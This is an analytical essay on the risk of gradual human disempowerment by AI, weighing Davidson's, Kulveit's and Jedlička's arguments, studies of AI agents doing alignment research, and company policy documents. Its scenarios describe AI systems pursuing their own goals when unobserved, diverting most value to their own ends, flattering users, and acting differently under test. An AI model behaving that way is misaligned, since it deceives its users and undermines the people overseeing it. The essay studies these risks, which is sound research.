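The definition also affects whether handing over decisions is bad. Davidson thinks it could be a grave mistake not to hand control to well-aligned AI, because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. On his account, people keep what matters if decisions turn out as they would have wanted. But people can be treated well and still have no influence, and someone who values only good treatment has less reason to care about the agenda.

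### Davidson's own version of the threat

Davidson tried to write the most convincing story he could. In it, about 20 companies in several competing blocs develop leading AI models, and hundreds more adapt them into products. The systems do not seek power, but they have their own goals and pursue them when they can get away with it. People who use them gain an advantage over people who don't, even though the systems spend more and more resources on things no human values.

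People then adopt beliefs that justify what they are doing. Some decide that AI systems deserve to inherit the future, and others say they don't care what happens in 20 years. People prefer AI products that agree with them, so companies stop offering truthful advice on the subject. Eventually, owners who want to stay competitive have to use AI systems that give them a tiny benefit and divert more than 99% of the value to the systems' own ends.

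Governments could fail to stop gradual disempowerment even if they wanted to. Before one country's AI system could rely on commitments made by another country's system, it would have to inspect that system's training data and code. The second country could refuse the inspection because it couldn't verify that the inspecting system would keep its secrets.

He also tried to tell a version of the story in which alignment is solved. In this version, companies know how to build truthful AI but do not sell it, because it makes them look bad and customers prefer flattery. Employees use the same flattering systems, so they come to believe the company's account of itself. A few people insist on truthful AI, but they control less than 1% of the world's wealth. They could keep that share by copying richer owners' strategies, but they would be outvoted if humanity votes on how to use the resources of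 space.

Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, and the Claude study somewhat supports one part of it, since users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for distortion. But he still doubts it. AI systems have to be truthful wherever people can check them, which might make them truthful elsewhere too, and employees have strong reasons to want accurate advice. Radical cultural change also often happens as older generations die, and he expects people to live much longer.

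### Can it wait?

Davidson argues that gradual disempowerment would unfold in public, so people would understand it better as it happened and could use more powerful AI to fix it. An AI takeover or a coup, by contrast, might leave no time to respond. He thinks this is a reason to leave most of the work on gradual disempowerment until later.

Davidson also doubts that AI would stay moderately misaligned for long, because millions of AI systems would be working on alignment. After ten generations of AI, misalignment would fall to about a thousandth of its original level if each generation halved it, or grow to about 2.6 times that level if each made it 10% worse. It would stay moderate only if progress and new difficulties roughly cancelled out. In Davidson's own story, one way this could happen is that alignment gets harder as AI systems become more intelligent and do more complicated things.

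*Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (Kulveit, 2025) responds to people who want to leave gradual disempowerment to aligned AI. Kulveit asks how someone would come to have a superhuman AI system aligned to them personally. A powerful company or government will probably have built it, and weaker AI systems will already have made people less important inside that institution. Those earlier changes affect whose interests the superhuman system serves.

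People may also lose the means to respond, such as effective strikes, while they wait for better evidence. A reader of Kulveit's post warned that "gradual" suggests decades, but the process might take only a few months to several years.

Davidson's advice is therefore safest for measures that people could still adopt later, such as better government software. It is riskier for guaranteed rights or shares, which citizens have to secure while they can still bargain.

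### People might fight back

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI while society slides towards breakdown without much opposition. He says that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that could slow or stop the process.

English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Jedlička expects larger conflicts between people whose jobs depend on the AI industry and people whom it has displaced, many of them skilled professionals who know how to organise. He calls it a "social singularity" when the mere expectation of very advanced AI provokes a reaction strong enough to redirect its development.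 The European Union, the United States and China could also diverge because their institutions differ.

This makes a smooth, worldwide loss of influence less likely, but gives little indication of what would happen instead. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' effect was often short-lived, and that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-assisted security forces to contain a revolution. Decay could also interrupt AI progress, since AI companies need reliable electricity and courts that enforce contracts.

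Researchers could find out which kinds of resistance worked and what they depended on. If most successful movements relied on strikes, people would have to strike before AI replaced them as workers, but they might have longer to act if more movements relied on votes, lawsuits or sympathetic officials.

### Can AI systems do the research?

AI systems can already do some alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude Opus 4.8 agents try to fix ten faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, tested it and shared the results.

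The best methods reduced all ten faults, including on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that, for deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20%. The agents had an advantage in this comparison, because the 28 human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But the agents also cost less, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for a person.

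The agents did well on problems that people had already reduced to a score. When they trained against only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. A government that asked such agents to raise a single index of human influence could expect the same problem.

AI systems are much worse at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) showed models 92 pairs of AI safety proposals and asked which proposal in each pair experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. With so few pairs, a model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. Almost all the other models scored near chance, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, which were among the best on general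 tests of AI agents.

The weakness also appears outside safety research. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why some research is harder to hand over to AI. A "crisp" task, such as proving a theorem, has a clear test of success. A "fuzzy" task does not, though people may still judge it well, as when they recognise a bus in a photograph. The dangerous tasks are fuzzy ones that people systematically misjudge. AI systems trained on human approval will make the mistakes people are least likely to notice.

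Research on gradual disempowerment involves both measurements with clear answers, such as how many planted errors a reviewer catches, and questions that are harder to settle, such as whether a country's citizens still have meaningful influence. People may judge that influence badly, especially if they enjoy the results or get most of their opinions from AI.

Combining the evidence is another fuzzy task. Suppose four studies each conclude that a guaranteed income would protect people's influence, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all four are wrong is 0.16%. If all four depend on the assumption that states will keep respecting property, and can be wrong only if that assumption is false, the chance is 20%. A thousand more studies by copies of one AI system could repeat the same assumption.

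Researchers on gradual disempowerment have an advantage over alignment researchers because they can safely test some proposals on a small scale. Bowkis and colleagues worry that alignment researchers cannot safely release a dangerous system to see whether their assessment was right. A town, however, can give an assembly control of its parks budget and try something else if nobody attends. But small experiments cannot show what happens to a whole state once it no longer needs its people.

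AI agents could therefore take over much of the measurement now. People still have to decide what kind of influence is worth keeping and when the evidence is good enough to act on. If they left those decisions to AI systems too, the research would itself contribute to gradual disempowerment.

### Why researchers stay where they are

Kulveit thinks many alignment researchers avoid the argument about gradual disempowerment without refuting it. In what he calls a "shell game", someone worried about the economy expects the state to help, someone worried about the state relies on culture, and nobody explains what happens if all three fail for the same reason. In a "flinch", a listener follows the argument but then turns to a more familiar risk, or to a detail such as whether machines will ever give better massages than humans. He adds that AI companies have little interest in the subject because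 their founders planned for technical risks and for struggles over who controls AI.

Readers of the post offered simpler explanations. One had stopped after the executive summary because the scenario looked unlikely. Another had spent 20 to 30 minutes on the paper and still found it hard to tell what it claimed. A third thought people consciously prefer less vague, more "shovel-ready" problems, and asked for detailed stories about what a particular state might look like in five years. Kulveit replied that the introduction takes ten minutes to read. He also admits he doesn't know what is going on. Even if he is right about people's motives, their conclusion could still be correct.

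An alignment researcher who took the argument seriously decided to stay in technical work because it was going well, but suggested that others consider switching. Some simple arithmetic supports this division of labour. Suppose the first people on a problem achieve the most, so that each doubling of their number removes the same amount of risk. The value of adding one more person is then proportional to

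$$\frac{k\,p}{n}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the catastrophe, $n$ is the number of people already working on it, and $k$ measures how tractable the problem is. Suppose 1,000 people work on misalignment, which has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and ten work on gradual disempowerment, which has a 1% chance. If the problems are equally tractable, an extra person is worth ten times as much on gradual disempowerment. That advantage lasts until about 90 of the 1,010 researchers work on it.

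The probabilities and the 1,000 are invented, but the tenfold difference between the probabilities comes from Davidson, and the ten matches the upper end of a survey's estimate of five to ten full-time researchers on system-wide alignment. On these numbers, the field could sensibly move some people, though not most, even if Davidson is right. The case for moving them disappears if gradual disempowerment is only a tenth as tractable as misalignment, which is roughly what people mean when they complain that it isn't shovel-ready.

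### Where the effort has gone

The 2025 paper has clearly influenced some work. Fujimoto and Benz adopted three of its questions for military AI, and 80,000 Hours published a guide for people considering a career working on gradual disempowerment. The study of 1.5 million Claude conversations is the best sign of interest inside an AI company, since two of the 2025 paper's co-authors worked on it with Anthropic staff.

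Company documents are harder to interpret. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to avoid damaging the structures that support good collective decisions and self-government. Anthropic notes that people who seize power illegitimately have needed many others to cooperate, such as soldiers and officials, and asks Claude to refuse as one of them might. This resembles Kulveit's point about police officers who can disobey a dictator. But the request mainly addresses power concentration, and it would not stop a ministry from lawfully replacing its staff with Claude. The idea that rulers need cooperation is also much older than the 2025 paper, so the resemblance does not show that the paper influenced Anthropic.

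OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists human agency among five values but makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation. This is still largely alignment with a single operator, which would not stop competing firms from dropping human oversight. Neither document shows that a company has moved staff or money to work on gradual disempowerment.

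Much new alignment research still concerns individual AI systems. Chen and colleagues chose ten faults that researchers already study widely, all of them in how a single model behaves. Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK government's AI Security Institute, examine how researchers could know that the next AI system is not secretly pursuing its own goals. Both the automated research and TASTE came out of Anthropic's fellowship programme, which trains people for alignment research.

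Research on gradual disempowerment still has little money and few staff. In February 2025, Kulveit guessed that fewer than ten economists took the problem seriously, and said its mix of disciplines made it hard to pitch to grantmakers. Four months later, he reported that his group had nearly stopped its experiments on bargaining between AI systems for lack of funds. The idea has gained readers and a few prominent studies, but there is little evidence that alignment researchers have broadly changed their priorities.

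### Three ways to inspect a benefits office

A researcher's priorities would affect even a routine inspection, for example if a government asked them whether the AI system it uses to decide who receives disability benefits is safe.

| Researcher's priority | What the researcher tests | What the researcher recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | Whether the system hides mistakes or behaves differently when it detects a test | Better training and monitoring |
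| Power concentration | Whether a minister could secretly order it to refuse benefits to political opponents | Public records of its instructions, and several people's approval for any change |
| Gradual disempowerment | Whether staff could still decide claims without it, and whether claimants can get a bad rule changed | Regular practice without the system, and a legal right to force a review |

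Suppose a government office uses an AI system to handle claims, and the system is honest and nobody has tampered with it. Over ten years, the office shrinks from 400 staff to 12. Claimants wait less and the system makes fewer mistakes, but nobody in the office can still explain the rules, and ministers stop answering complaints about the rules. Researchers looking only for misalignment or a secret power grab would probably find nothing wrong.

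Davidson could reply that claimants with truthful AI advisers would notice the problem and vote for a government that fixed it. Researchers could test this by giving such advisers to claimants in only some districts, then checking after an election whether the claimants with advisers had got any rules changed.
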